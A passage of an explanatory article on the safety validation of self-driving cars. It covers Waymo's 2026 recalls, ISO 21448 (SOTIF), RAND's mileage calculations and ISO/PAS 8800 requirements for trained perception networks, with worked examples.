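Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, filed two recalls on 19 November 2026. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that one recall concerned cars driving into closed freeway lanes and the second concerned cars responding wrongly to officers directing traffic. Each recall covered 4,488 vehicles, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. Neither article mentions a broken part.

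Between 1 October and 6 November, eight Waymo cars entered lanes that had been closed with cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles. On 6 November, Waymo restricted where its cars could drive, but three more entered a closed zone on 9 November. There were no collisions, but Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that California's motor vehicle department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo suspended freeway trips while it worked on a remedy.

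It had already recalled 3,871 vehicles in June for entering freeway construction zones, and NHTSA (2026) lists the affected component as self-driving software. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives the cause as wrongly prioritizing the avoidance of other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". Engineers can write down an order of priority and test whether the software follows it. A closed lane, like a pedestrian, is harder to specify, because crews mark closures in many ways and no list of cone patterns would be complete. Better chips would not have kept the cars out of these lanes, because a fault-free ASIL D computer running the same software would behave the same way.

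The other recall followed a crash in May. An officer signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then hid the officer from view. When the junction looked clear, the car set off without permission and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind an obstruction. Waymo found that its software did not reliably keep obeying an officer's command once the officer was out of sight. It finished updating the fleet on 6 November.

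In this case, the car's perception worked at first, and it understood the officer's signal. The missing rule, to stay stopped until the officer signals otherwise, is easy to write. If the software requirements included it, the methods of ISO 26262 Part 6 could check that the code obeys it. But the standard's hazard analysis starts from the ways an item can malfunction, and this car was working as designed, so engineers who followed the standard could easily have left the rule out. SOTIF covers the search for such situations before they cause a crash.

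## How does SOTIF treat a system that is unsafe without being faulty?

SOTIF, short for "safety of the intended functionality", is the subject of ISO 21448, which covers cars that work as designed and are still dangerous, either because the engineers overlooked a situation or because the sensors and software can't handle it. Engineers decide how much risk is acceptable and look for situations in which the car behaves dangerously. They then change the design or restrict the car's use, and test whether the remaining risk is low enough.

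ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019) was a "publicly available specification", a preliminary kind of standard. The full standard that replaced it, ISO (2022), covers every level of driving automation and adds a clause on monitoring cars after they go on sale. It excludes functions for which engineers already have trusted methods, such as airbags and stability control. The British edition, BSI's *Road vehicles. Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), is current but under review.

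### Weaknesses and what triggers them

ISO calls the underlying weakness a functional insufficiency. It can be an insufficiency of specification, which is a gap or mistake in what the engineers asked for, or a performance insufficiency, which is a technical limit such as a sensor's short range. If the specification omits an uncommon road sign, for example, the car can't handle that sign. Waymo's missing rule about officers who are out of sight is also an insufficiency of specification.

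A weakness causes trouble only when something in the situation activates it. ISO calls that something a triggering condition. In ISO's example, an emergency-braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes. The weakness is the inaccurate perception, and the triggering condition is whatever made this sign look like a vehicle.

People can also use a function in ways the manufacturer didn't intend but should expect, which ISO calls reasonably foreseeable misuse. A driver might switch on a motorway function in a town, where the car ignores a stop sign. ISO classes this as direct misuse, because the misuse itself can trigger the dangerous behaviour. If the driver falls asleep while a Level 2 system steers, the misuse is indirect, because it doesn't cause the system's error but leaves nobody to correct it. Deliberate tampering is outside the standard.

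ISO treats these weaknesses separately from systematic faults because ISO 26262 "assumes that the intended functionality is safe" and covers only departures from that functionality.

### Four kinds of scenario

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known to the engineers and whether they make the car behave dangerously. The examples are for a camera-based emergency-braking function.

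| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a stationary car in daylight, which the system detects | Area 2: a low sun that makes the car brake for nothing |
| Unknown | Area 4: an odd trailer that nobody tested but the system would detect | Area 3: a reflection that nobody has thought of and that would also cause false braking |

Analysis and testing move scenarios from area 3 to area 2, and design changes then move them to area 1. This repeats until the risk left in the two hazardous areas is low enough. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) points out that an area's size represents the number of scenarios and not their risk, so a small area isn't necessarily safe. For example, one scenario that occurs on every commute can contribute more risk than a thousand that almost never occur.

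### Low sun and emergency braking

Suppose a car is driving toward a low sun on a wet road. The driver is responsible for the car. The camera picks up a bright streak on the asphalt, the network mistakes it for a stationary vehicle, and the car brakes hard, even though nothing in it is broken.

The engineers first describe the function's speed range, its sensors and the sensors' known limits. They then list the hazards, which here are braking unnecessarily and failing to brake.

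For each hazard, developers set an acceptance criterion, which defines how much risk is reasonable. ISO suggests, for example, deriving an accident rate per kilometre from traffic statistics. The carmaker in this example accepts one injury crash caused by false braking per 100 million kilometres.

Crashes this rare are hard to test for, so the engineers derive a validation target, a value they can measure against to argue that the car meets the criterion. If 1 in 100 false brakings ends in an injury crash, the target is at most one false braking per million kilometres.

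To show with 95% confidence that false brakings occur less than once per million kilometres, the car must drive about 3 million kilometres without one. If events occur at an average rate r per kilometre, the chance of seeing none in d kilometres is e^(−rd). As with the samples of injected faults, 95% confidence requires this chance to be at most 5%, so d must be at least ln(20)/r, or about 3/r.

Next, the engineers look for triggering conditions. Low sun is one candidate, and ISO mentions that the optical properties of the windscreen can matter too. If 2% of all driving is towards a low sun, and low sun is the only trigger, the car is allowed to brake falsely once per 20,000 kilometres of such driving. Driving 60,000 kilometres towards a low sun without false braking then gives the same evidence as 3 million kilometres of ordinary driving without it.

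That saving depends on the 2% estimate. If the true share is 4%, the engineers need a clean run of 120,000 kilometres. Other triggers, such as overhead signs, also need part of the allowance. If low sun gets only a tenth of it, the clean run grows from 60,000 to 600,000 kilometres.

In the first 60,000 kilometres, the car brakes falsely 12 times, which is four times the allowed rate. The standard lists remedies that include modifying the system, restricting the function and handing control to the driver. The carmaker could fit a camera that handles strong contrast better and retrain the network. Or it could narrow the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the function is designed to work, by switching emergency braking off whenever the sun is in the camera's view.

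This restriction prevents the false braking, but it removes emergency braking when the driver may be dazzled too. The driver behind faces the same sun, so the figure of 1 crash in 100 false brakings may be too low. If the true figure in low sun is 1 in 50, the allowed rate of false braking halves and the test distance doubles.

If the carmaker changes the camera or the network, it has to repeat the test. One false braking in the second run doesn't automatically fail the test, but it raises the required distance from 60,000 to about 95,000 kilometres. Developers can reduce the driving by replaying recorded sensor data through the new software, as NVIDIA describes for its own system. But recordings from the old camera don't show what a new camera would have seen.

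Low sun is a known scenario, so the engineers can measure its risk directly. To measure the risk from unknown scenarios, they need long drives in ordinary traffic, in this case the full 3 million kilometres. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) quotes two conditions for concluding that the function is safe enough. The remaining risk must be below the acceptance criteria, and there must be "no known scenario that could lead to an unreasonable risk for specific road users". A car that rarely brakes falsely overall, but does so whenever a motorcyclist follows it, would fail the second condition.

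If the evidence holds, the engineers recommend release, and the carmaker then monitors the cars on the road. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driving 12,000 kilometres a year, covers 1.2 billion kilometres a year. At exactly the permitted rate, those cars would brake falsely 1,200 times a year and cause 12 injury crashes. If the carmaker expects 100 false brakings a month but counts 300, it has to find the cause, which might be repair shops fitting windscreens that scatter more light.

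### Why 275 million miles?

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this arithmetic to driverless cars. US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles that the cars must drive without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

The distance grows with every death, even if the car is no worse than a human driver:

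| Deaths during the test | Miles needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |

Showing that a car is better than human drivers takes far more driving. Kalra and Paddock calculate that if the car's true death rate is 20% lower, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would take 11 billion miles. Less driving is needed for more common events. Reported injuries occur about 70 times as often as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the car matches human drivers on injuries.

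*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises estimates by RAND, Mobileye and Volvo for using a bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This objection doesn't affect RAND's figure of 275 million miles, because Kalra and Paddock calculated it with an exact formula. They used the bell curve for their billion-mile figures, where they expected dozens of deaths.

The benchmark also changes over time. The US death rate per 100 million miles was 1.73 in 1994, 1.09 in 2013 and about 1.2 in 2024. The 2024 rate would shorten the failure-free distance to about 250 million miles.

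### Waymo's 271 million miles

In September 2026, Waymo published an analysis of more than 270 million miles driven without a human driver up to the end of June. This is almost exactly RAND's distance, over which human drivers would have caused about three deaths at the 2013 rate.

The table gives Waymo's comparison with human drivers over the same distance in the same cities. The pedestrian figures come from Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, and the last column is calculated from the two before it.

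| Crashes with | Reduction | Crashes avoided | Crashes Waymo had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% | 841 | about 185 |
| An airbag deployment | 82% | 357 | about 78 |
| An injured pedestrian | 93% | 86 | 6 or 7 |
| A serious injury or death | 95% | 55 | about 3 |

Three serious crashes is a small number, and luck may have played a part. But even if the long-run average for this distance were nine, the reduction would still be about 85%.

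The human benchmark involves judgement. According to Clubic, Waymo raises it with a 32% correction because people don't report every minor injury crash to the police. Without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about three quarters.

Independent support also comes from IIHS, a research institute funded by US car insurers. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* covers about 50 million driverless miles and reports 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers had.

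Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human average used for comparison with Waymo includes old cars and distracted drivers. They think the comparison mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. A regulator who wants fewer people hurt can reasonably base the acceptance criterion on the traffic Waymo joins, but one deciding between Waymo and a new car with good driver assistance needs a stricter benchmark.

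Clubic notes that Waymo hasn't driven far enough to analyse fatal crashes separately, so how its death rate compares with that of human drivers remains unsettled. *Data*, a June 2026 news article from Arizona, reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after another car hit him. The human death rate includes deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to count this one. If it were the only death, Waymo would need 435 million miles for the comparison. It added 50 million between March and June, so it could reach that total in about ten months without another death.

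### What updates and new cities do to the evidence

The calculation assumes that the same car drives all the miles under the same conditions. Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University for about 30 years, objects in a post to a mailing list for safety engineers that every software update or change in the surroundings may invalidate earlier experience (Koopman 2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*). He also warns that companies have an incentive to choose a human baseline that favors their cars.

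Waymo drives about 17 million miles a month. If it released new software monthly, each version would drive only about that far before being replaced. Even if no one died, this would show only that the version's death rate is below 18 per 100 million miles, a limit about 16 times the human rate.

Injury crashes are common enough to help detect an update that makes the cars less safe. Over 17 million miles, Waymo's benchmark predicts about 64 injury crashes for human drivers, while Waymo's cars average about 12. An update that made the cars drive as badly as the benchmark would show up in the crash data within weeks, though one that worsened only a rare but deadly situation might not.

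Most updates change only part of the software, so discarding all earlier miles after each one would be too strict. But someone has to argue that the old evidence still applies, because the mileage alone doesn't show that it does.

New areas raise the same difficulty. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but the sample was small. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 92 million miles in Phoenix and 8.6 million in Atlanta. The overall 82% figure is weak evidence of how safe Waymo is in a city where it has just started.

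Ladkin (2025), replying to Koopman in the same thread, defended the RAND report, which concluded that developers can't demonstrate safety by driving. He considers neither the question nor the calculation dated. Waymo has since covered the failure-free distance with a fleet of thousands, rather than the 100 cars in RAND's example, but it did so with paying passengers on board. RAND's main point, that nobody can collect this evidence before release, still holds.

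### Why are there no levels?

ISO 21448 has no equivalent of the ASIL, so a carmaker that orders a chip to ASIL B can't specify a similar SOTIF level for a pedestrian detector. The standard also has no list of methods that get stricter as the hazard gets worse.

The acceptance criterion partly serves the same purpose as an ASIL, because a criterion ten times stricter requires ten times as much failure-free driving. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), even hazards rated QM, which receive no ASIL, need acceptance criteria and validation targets. One example is emergency braking that misses a traffic jam while the driver is responsible.

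This works for events common enough to measure. Deaths are so rare that the necessary test distances can't be driven before release, so a prescribed set of stricter methods would help for them.

### Who sets the numbers?

*Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a literature review, finds that ISO 21448 suggests 16 methods for evaluating residual risk but sets no limits on the number or probability of hazardous scenarios. The carmaker in the low-sun example chose a limit of one injury crash per 100 million kilometres. A competitor could choose one per 10 million, test over a tenth of the distance, and still follow the standard. A claim that a system was "developed to ISO 21448" therefore means little unless the carmaker also publishes its criterion.

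ISO has a reasonable defence for not setting a single worldwide risk target. It defines unreasonable risk by what society finds morally acceptable, and validation targets depend on the market and the scenarios. A single number would be too strict for some functions and too lax for others. The standard instead points to general principles, such as that a new system must be at least as safe as the one it replaces and that risk must be as low as reasonably practicable.

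*Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) notes that the SOTIF standard refers to "performance targets" for elements such as a detector without defining the term. None of the earlier work the paper reviews examines whether a detector that meets its target under one condition also meets it under another. For example, a neural network that detects 99.9% of vehicles in camera images on an overcast day may detect far fewer when the camera faces a low sun.

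Even a strict limit on average risk can allow harm to be concentrated on one group. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines driverless cars cutting US road deaths from 40,000 to 10,000 a year, with every victim a child on a school crossing. He argues that the public would not accept this. ISO 21448's condition about specific road users is meant to rule out such a result, but it applies only to scenarios that the engineers know about.

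### Can anyone run out of unknown hazards?

Rare situations are individually unlikely but extremely numerous, according to Koopman in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. This defeats the strategy of driving, finding problems and fixing them. Suppose there are a million different dangerous situations, each occurring once per billion miles, so that one of them occurs every thousand miles on average. In 10 million miles, a test fleet meets about 10,000 of them. Even if engineers fix every one, they remove only 1% of the danger, and a dangerous situation still occurs about every 1,010 miles.

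If the same danger came from ten situations, each occurring once every 10,000 miles, the fleet would encounter all ten almost immediately. A developer can tell the two cases apart by checking whether new problems keep appearing at the same rate after each round of fixes.

The standard requires engineers to show by statistical testing that the risk from unknown hazards is low enough, but not to find every hazard. Koopman agrees that the question "was never about catching them all", but he doubts that robotaxis can reach that level of risk soon by training alone. Robotaxi companies already use remote human assistants for situations the software can't resolve. This works only if the car detects that it needs help, and neural networks tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations.

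The 3/r rule can put an upper bound on the total rate of unknown hazards without identifying any of them. The bound holds only for the roads, weather and software tested, so it no longer holds once a fix changes the software.

### What can a chip maker claim?

ISO defines the intended functionality at the vehicle level. A chip maker has no defined driving environment, trained network or acceptance criterion, so it can't show that the risk from missed pedestrians is low enough.

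An accelerator with no faults can still contribute to unsafe behaviour, because ISO lists "limited calculation performance" as an example of a performance insufficiency. An accelerator might process 30 images a second but drop to 10 when a crowded street gives it more objects to handle, or when a hot day forces it to slow down. If the software needs three images to confirm an obstacle, confirmation then takes 300 milliseconds instead of 100. At 50 km/h, the car travels an extra 2.8 metres before it starts to brake. The carmaker has to learn about this delay from the chip maker, because the FMEDA doesn't cover it.

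The chip maker can also document how its conversion tools round numbers, because rounding to 8 bits can push a pedestrian's score just below the detection threshold.

ISO 21448 has a section on the "SOTIF-related element out of context", the counterpart of a chip developed for an assumed use under ISO 26262. A careful SOTIF claim for a chip would therefore list the chip's performance limits, the conditions that trigger them and the vendor's assumed use, but would not include a failure rate for perception.

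Consistent with this, the certificates and assessments that NVIDIA lists in its safety report cover functional safety, cybersecurity and UN vehicle rules, but none is for SOTIF. NVIDIA also supplies perception software, so it has more responsibility than a company that sells only chips. The report's example is that perception failures must be "sufficiently rare", but it gives no rate. A buyer who hears that a chip or its software "meets SOTIF" should ask for the vehicle function, the ODD, the network version and the acceptance criterion behind the claim.

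## What does ISO/PAS 8800 ask of a trained network?

ISO/PAS 8800 asks developers to set measurable safety requirements for a network, specify its data, test the network and argue, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. It sets no minimum performance.

ISO published the 172-page ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024. Like the first version of the SOTIF standard, it is a Publicly Available Specification (PAS). A PAS is valid for three years and can be renewed once, after which ISO must convert it into another kind of document or withdraw it.

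The specification applies to safety-related systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles, except mopeds. Unlike SOTIF, it also covers AI that doesn't perceive the surroundings, such as an engine controller that uses AI to tune itself. The three sources of risk ISO names are output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors. An output insufficiency is a wrong answer from a network in which nothing has broken, such as the 0.41 score for the woman in the black coat.

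ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover hazard analysis. The team building the network receives the ASIL and the acceptance criterion from the vehicle-level work under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448.

### What the team has to produce

The work follows a "reference AI safety life cycle", which teams go through repeatedly as testing exposes weaknesses. The main results are these:

| Stage | What the team produces |
|---|---|
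| Safety requirements | A definition of the inputs the network must handle, its safety requirements, and a list of known weaknesses with the conditions in which they appear |
| Design | An architecture, a development process and the trained network |
| Data | A data life cycle, requirements for the data, and evidence from analysing the data for safety problems |
| Verification and validation | Test reports for the network alone and for the system that contains it |
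| Assurance argument | A structured argument that the network is safe enough, and an evaluation of that argument |
| Operation | Plans for collecting field data, reassessing the argument, and retraining and reapproving the network |

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for BSI, the British standards body, applies most of these stages to a stop-sign detector. The same steps work for a pedestrian detector. The example below uses an invented driverless shuttle that travels through a town at up to 50 km/h.

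### From a hazard to a number

Suppose the vehicle-level analysis allows the shuttle to miss a pedestrian in its path once per 10 million kilometres. If the shuttle meets such a pedestrian every 100 kilometres, it may miss 1 in 100,000. If its lidar detects 99 of every 100 pedestrians that the camera network misses, the network itself may miss 1 in 1,000.

The team then works out how far away the shuttle must detect the pedestrian. At 50 km/h the shuttle covers 7 metres during a half-second reaction time and about 19 metres while braking on a wet road, so it needs at least 26 metres, which the team rounds up to 30. A camera running at 30 frames a second takes 65 images of her as the shuttle approaches from 60 to 30 metres away.

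Hawkins reasons similarly, deriving requirements on single frames from the permitted number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. His wording on false detections is ambiguous, so the table gives the most sensible reading.

| Property | Stop signs (Hawkins) | Pedestrians (shuttle) |
|---|---|---|
| Real objects | Detected in 95% of frames within 80 m | Detected in 95% of frames between 60 and 30 m |
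| False detections | Fewer than 1% of frames | Fewer than 1% of frames |
| Position | Within 1.2 m | Within 0.5 m |

These requirements are measurable, but they don't guarantee that the network meets the 1-in-1,000 limit. A network could detect the same 95 of every 100 pedestrians in every frame and never detect the other five. It would meet the 95% requirement but miss 1 pedestrian in 20, which is 50 times the limit. The team also needs a per-pedestrian requirement, for example that no more than 1 pedestrian in 1,000 goes undetected for more than ten frames in a row.

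The false-detection limit also depends on the rest of the software. At 30 frames a second, a limit of 1% of frames allows up to 1,080 false pedestrians an hour. A shuttle that braked for each one would be unusable, so the tracking software has to filter out nearly all of them without discarding real people.

### Choosing a metric

Developers usually compare detectors by a standard score, so the team has to translate the requirements into one. Hawkins uses mean average precision (mAP) and requires at least 0.90. Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the network reports. For one class of object, average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is large when a detector finds most objects with few false alarms. mAP is the mean of average precision over all classes.

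A detection counts as correct if the network's box overlaps the true box enough. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together.

Hawkins warns that a combined score needs a justification. For example, a detector that finds 90 of 100 pedestrians with no false alarms has an average precision of 0.90. It meets the mAP requirement but fails the requirement to detect pedestrians in 95% of frames.

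The network can get a pedestrian's position wrong too. Suppose a pedestrian 50 metres away is 34 pixels tall in the image, and the network draws a box that is the right width but only 27 pixels tall because it stops at her shins. The overlap is 79%, well above the 50% pass mark many developers use. If the software estimates distance from the height of the box, it places her 63 metres away.

Hawkins proposes to show that a box with too little overlap also breaks the distance requirement. The safety argument instead needs to show that every box with enough overlap is close enough to the true position. A team could avoid both problems by testing recall and distance error directly and using mAP only to compare candidate networks.

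### Specifying the data

ISO requires the team to trace its data requirements to the safety requirements. Hawkins groups them under four criteria, which for the shuttle could look like this:

- **Relevance:** the images come from a camera like the shuttle's, mounted at the same height, in the kind of town where it will drive.
- **Accuracy:** each label surrounds the whole person, including any part hidden behind a parked car.
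- **Balance:** the training images include enough children, wheelchair users and people pushing bicycles, even though they are rare in ordinary traffic.
- **Completeness:** the images cover every realistic combination of conditions.

Completeness is the hardest. Hawkins lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign, which makes 1,728 combinations. His data set has about 52,000 images of 43 kinds of sign, or roughly 1,200 per kind, so it can't show every kind of sign in every combination. Some combinations are unrealistic, such as thick fog with strong glare, but many realistic ones will still have few examples.

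In the use case, the images contained too little heavy rain, so the team added synthetic images. It used simple formulas for fog and generative AI for rain and glare, then checked random samples. ISO/PAS 8800 excludes specific guidance on software tools that use AI, so the team has to judge for itself whether the synthetic rain resembles real rain.

The images also came from German roads, although the vehicle was meant for Britain. The team removed signs that Britain doesn't use, but removing signs doesn't add the British ones that are absent from German roads.

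ISO/PAS 8800 also requires a safety analysis of the data to find gaps and their causes. For instance, if the shuttle's recording team worked only during office hours, the set would contain few people in dark coats on unlit streets. The team would have to record at night, because more photographs taken at noon would not help, and then check whether the network improved.

### Choosing and training the network

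The team must justify its choice of AI technology and the measures it takes to meet the requirements. Some measures are part of the architecture, such as a step in Hawkins's system that can reject images that are too dark or noisy before they reach the network. A rejection may put the vehicle into a safe state. Other measures are part of training, and ISO's August 2024 draft lists examples such as altering training images to make the network more robust, detecting inputs unlike the training data, and calibrating the network's confidence.

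Calibration matters for the woman in the black coat. A score of 0.41 is calibrated if 41% of the objects that receive it are pedestrians. A threshold of 0.5 then discards an object with a 41% chance of being a person. The team might lower the threshold at night and accept more false detections, or pass the score on to software that also uses lidar. If the scores aren't calibrated, the team can't tell from a score of 0.41 how likely the object is to be a pedestrian.

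Hawkins's team started with the weights of a network from a self-driving truck and trained many candidate networks. They discarded those that failed the requirements and chose the one that best balanced missed signs against false detections. A development log records the reasons for each decision, so an assessor can check whether the team chose the network for safety or only for its average score.

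### Testing it

ISO/PAS 8800 requires a pass or fail criterion for every test case, and the tests must cover the whole range of inputs the network has to handle. Hawkins has people outside the development team create the verification images and adds extra examples of the most difficult conditions.

An overall detection rate can hide a dangerous gap. Suppose the shuttle's network is tested on 10,000 pedestrians, 100 of them in dark clothes on unlit roads. It detects only 40 of those 100, but 9,504 of the other 9,900. The network passes with an overall rate of 95.4%, even though it misses most people dressed like the woman in the black coat.

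The team therefore has to set criteria for each condition. To show with 95% confidence that the network finds at least 95% of pedestrians in one condition, the team has to test it on 59 different pedestrians without a miss. If the shuttle's team uses 1,728 combinations, as Hawkins did, it needs about 102,000 pedestrians. Few teams could photograph that many, so they will have to merge conditions or use synthetic images, and justify either choice.

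Hawkins tested his network's tolerance of fog with DeepCert, a method that combines testing with formal verification (mathematical proof). The network kept an mAP of 0.9 up to a haze setting of 0.5. That setting describes how strongly the software altered the images, so the team still has to work out the equivalent visibility on a real road.

When a network fails, ISO/PAS 8800 requires the team to report the weakness and the conditions in which it occurs to the engineers responsible for the vehicle. Those engineers could restrict the shuttle to lit streets, add a thermal camera, or lower its speed at night. Validation then has to confirm that the network meets its requirements when built into the shuttle.

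### The argument and what happens after release

The assurance argument connects all this evidence to a claim. For the shuttle, the claim could be that the network detects pedestrians reliably enough to meet the 1-in-1,000 limit on the streets where it operates. Narrower claims about the requirements, the data, the choice of network and the tests would support it, each with its own evidence.

An annex to the ISO draft contains examples of "assurance claim points", places in an assurance argument where the team explains why an assumption, inference or piece of evidence deserves trust. One such point for the shuttle would be the link between synthetic and real fog. If the team has never compared the two, passing thousands of tests in synthetic fog adds little to the argument.

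The work continues while the shuttle is in service. The operation clause covers field data, regular reassessment of the argument, and the steps for retraining and redeploying a network. For example, if winter coats in a new city are darker than those in the training images, field data should show more late detections. The team then has to find the cause, correct it and repeat the affected tests before deploying a new network.

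### Which standard covers which cause?

The same missed pedestrian can have several causes, and the team has to deal with each one under the appropriate standard:

| Why the shuttle misses her | Where the team deals with it |
|---|---|
| A particle flips a bit in a weight | ISO 26262: hardware failure rates and safety mechanisms |
| A programming error crops the image wrongly | ISO 26262: software development |
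| The training data contains too few dark coats | ISO/PAS 8800: data requirements, building on ISO 21448 |
| Conversion for the shuttle's chip lowers her score | ISO/PAS 8800: comparison of the development and target environments |
| The shuttle drives on a street too dark for its camera | ISO 21448: changes to the vehicle or its ODD |

ISO 26262 therefore still applies in full to hardware and ordinary software. According to Hawkins, ISO/PAS 8800 requires teams to fulfil ISO 26262 when they argue that random hardware faults and "classic systematic faults" pose no unreasonable risk. His example covers neither kind of fault. A carmaker with a perfect argument under ISO/PAS 8800 would still need the chip's FMEDA and safety manual.

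ISO/PAS 8800 extends ISO 21448 with a model of how functional insufficiencies arise inside an AI system. The model helps the team trace a wrong output to a cause it can correct, such as a gap in the data, instead of recording only that the shuttle failed to detect someone.

### What is left for the accelerator maker

Developers usually train a network on data-centre hardware and then convert it for the car's accelerator. ISO/PAS 8800 requires them to identify the differences between the two environments and evaluate their effect on safety. The chip maker has much of the knowledge needed for this.

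The most common change is quantisation, which replaces 32-bit numbers with shorter ones, often 8-bit integers. An 8-bit number has 256 possible values, so if a layer's values lie between 0 and 6, the steps between them are about 0.024, and 0.1 is rounded to 0.094. If one unusual calibration image produces a value of 60 and the tool stretches the range to include it, the steps grow to 0.24 and 0.1 is rounded to 0. Faint signals, such as the outline of a dark coat against a dark road, are the most likely to disappear.

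The compiler, which translates the network into instructions for the chip, can cause differences too. It might merge several layers, replace an unsupported operation with an approximation, or resize images by a different method. Developers may also use distillation, training a smaller network to imitate a larger one. The smaller network is a new network, so the larger one's test results don't apply to it.

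Comparing average scores can miss such changes. Suppose the original and converted networks each find 9,600 of 10,000 pedestrians. The converted network could have lost 80 that the original found and gained 80 others. If most of the lost pedestrians were walking at night, the shuttle has become more dangerous although the network's score is the same. The team has to compare the networks image by image and by condition.

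ISO/PAS 8800 also has a clause on confidence in AI development frameworks and software tools. A chip maker can help by providing a simulator that reproduces the chip's arithmetic exactly, a list of operations that the compiler approximates, and a list of known errors for each version. Without these, a carmaker can still test the network on the chip, but it will struggle to explain why the results differ from those in the development framework or predict whether the next compiler release will introduce another difference.

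### Why there are no pass marks

Two teams can follow ISO/PAS 8800 and reach very different levels of safety. One could require a recall of 99.9% and the other 95%, as long as each justifies its number. The annex on typical performance metrics is informative, so none of its metrics are required. The specification covers machine learning in general and does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks, which most cars use for perception.

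ISO says the requirements lack detail because applications vary too widely and the technology is changing too quickly. The first reason is strong, since a recall of 95% might be enough for a detector whose output a lidar checks but dangerously low for one used alone. But ISO could still set minimum standards for the evidence, such as reporting the worst result for any condition along with the average. That rule would apply to any detector and would have exposed the shuttle's problem with dark coats.

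The specification still lets an assessor challenge each step, because developers have to write down their requirements, state what would count as failure and report known weaknesses. Under ISO 26262, an assessor can also compare an accelerator's SPFM with a published target.

Related documents don't supply the missing numbers either. ISO/IEC TR 5469 gives general guidance on AI in safety functions for all industries and classifies AI by its use and by how well existing safety standards fit it. ISO/IEC TS 22440 is a multi-part specification on functional safety and AI systems, with examples planned for *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* (ISO/IEC, 2024). ISO/TS 5083 covers the safety of automated driving systems and has an annex that applies ISO/PAS 8800 to them.

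### What could a certificate attest?

NVIDIA's Halos lab is accredited to inspect against ISO/PAS 8800, but that doesn't show how many products have passed. Embedded Computing Design wrote in March 2026 that most engineering teams were only beginning to understand what the specification meant for their next platform. Certificates for company procedures will therefore probably be more common at first than certificates for particular networks.

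A process certificate would cover only a company's procedures. A product certificate could show that an assessor examined the safety argument for one network version in one operational design domain and accepted it. Neither would mean that the network reached an ISO-defined level, because ISO defines none. A buyer should ask for the network's version, safety requirements and list of known weaknesses. A certificate for an accelerator or compiler alone could cover the conversion steps but not pedestrian detection.

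### What will replace it

ISO is preparing a successor. On 10 February 2026 the specification's catalogue status changed to "to be revised", though ISO still lists the 2024 edition as published. ISO considered a new PAS in two parts but dropped that plan in March, and on 7 October it registered two projects for a full International Standard. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) will define terms and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) will contain general requirements for any AI technology. Later parts can refine these requirements for machine learning, so detailed requirements for trained networks may take longer.

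Work on two supporting reports also began in June 2026 and is still under way. DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* (2026), an entry in the German standards body's project list, addresses the choice of metrics most directly. DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026) covers worked examples. Both will be technical reports, which set no requirements, so pass marks would have to come from the standard itself.

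The third edition of ISO 26262 is further along, although published dates conflict. In its July 2026 *Automotive Standards Update*, the training and consulting company Omnex expected the draft International Standard in late 2027 and publication in the second quarter of 2028. According to ISO's listing, the ballot on the draft of *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 5* (2026), which covers hardware, opened in October 2026 together with the ballot on Part 8, earlier than Omnex expected. Omnex's schedule was plausible when it appeared, because ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 7* was still a working draft in June.

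The ballot ends in early January 2027. At least 75% of the national bodies that vote must approve the draft, and then the final draft, according to ISO (2026). HORIBA MIRA's *Evolution of Functional Safety* (2025) forecast publication in late 2027. That is possible, but 2028 is also plausible, since the second edition took about two years to get from this stage to publication. ISO has not announced a date.

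UL Solutions expected the new edition of ISO 26262 to add guidance on training data and to align with ISO/PAS 8800. But the drafts of Parts 5 and 8 still exclude the "nominal performance" of electronic systems. They also exempt systems already under development when the new edition appears, so a chip now in development could reach the road under the 2018 edition.

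## Can a safety monitor make up for an unproven network?

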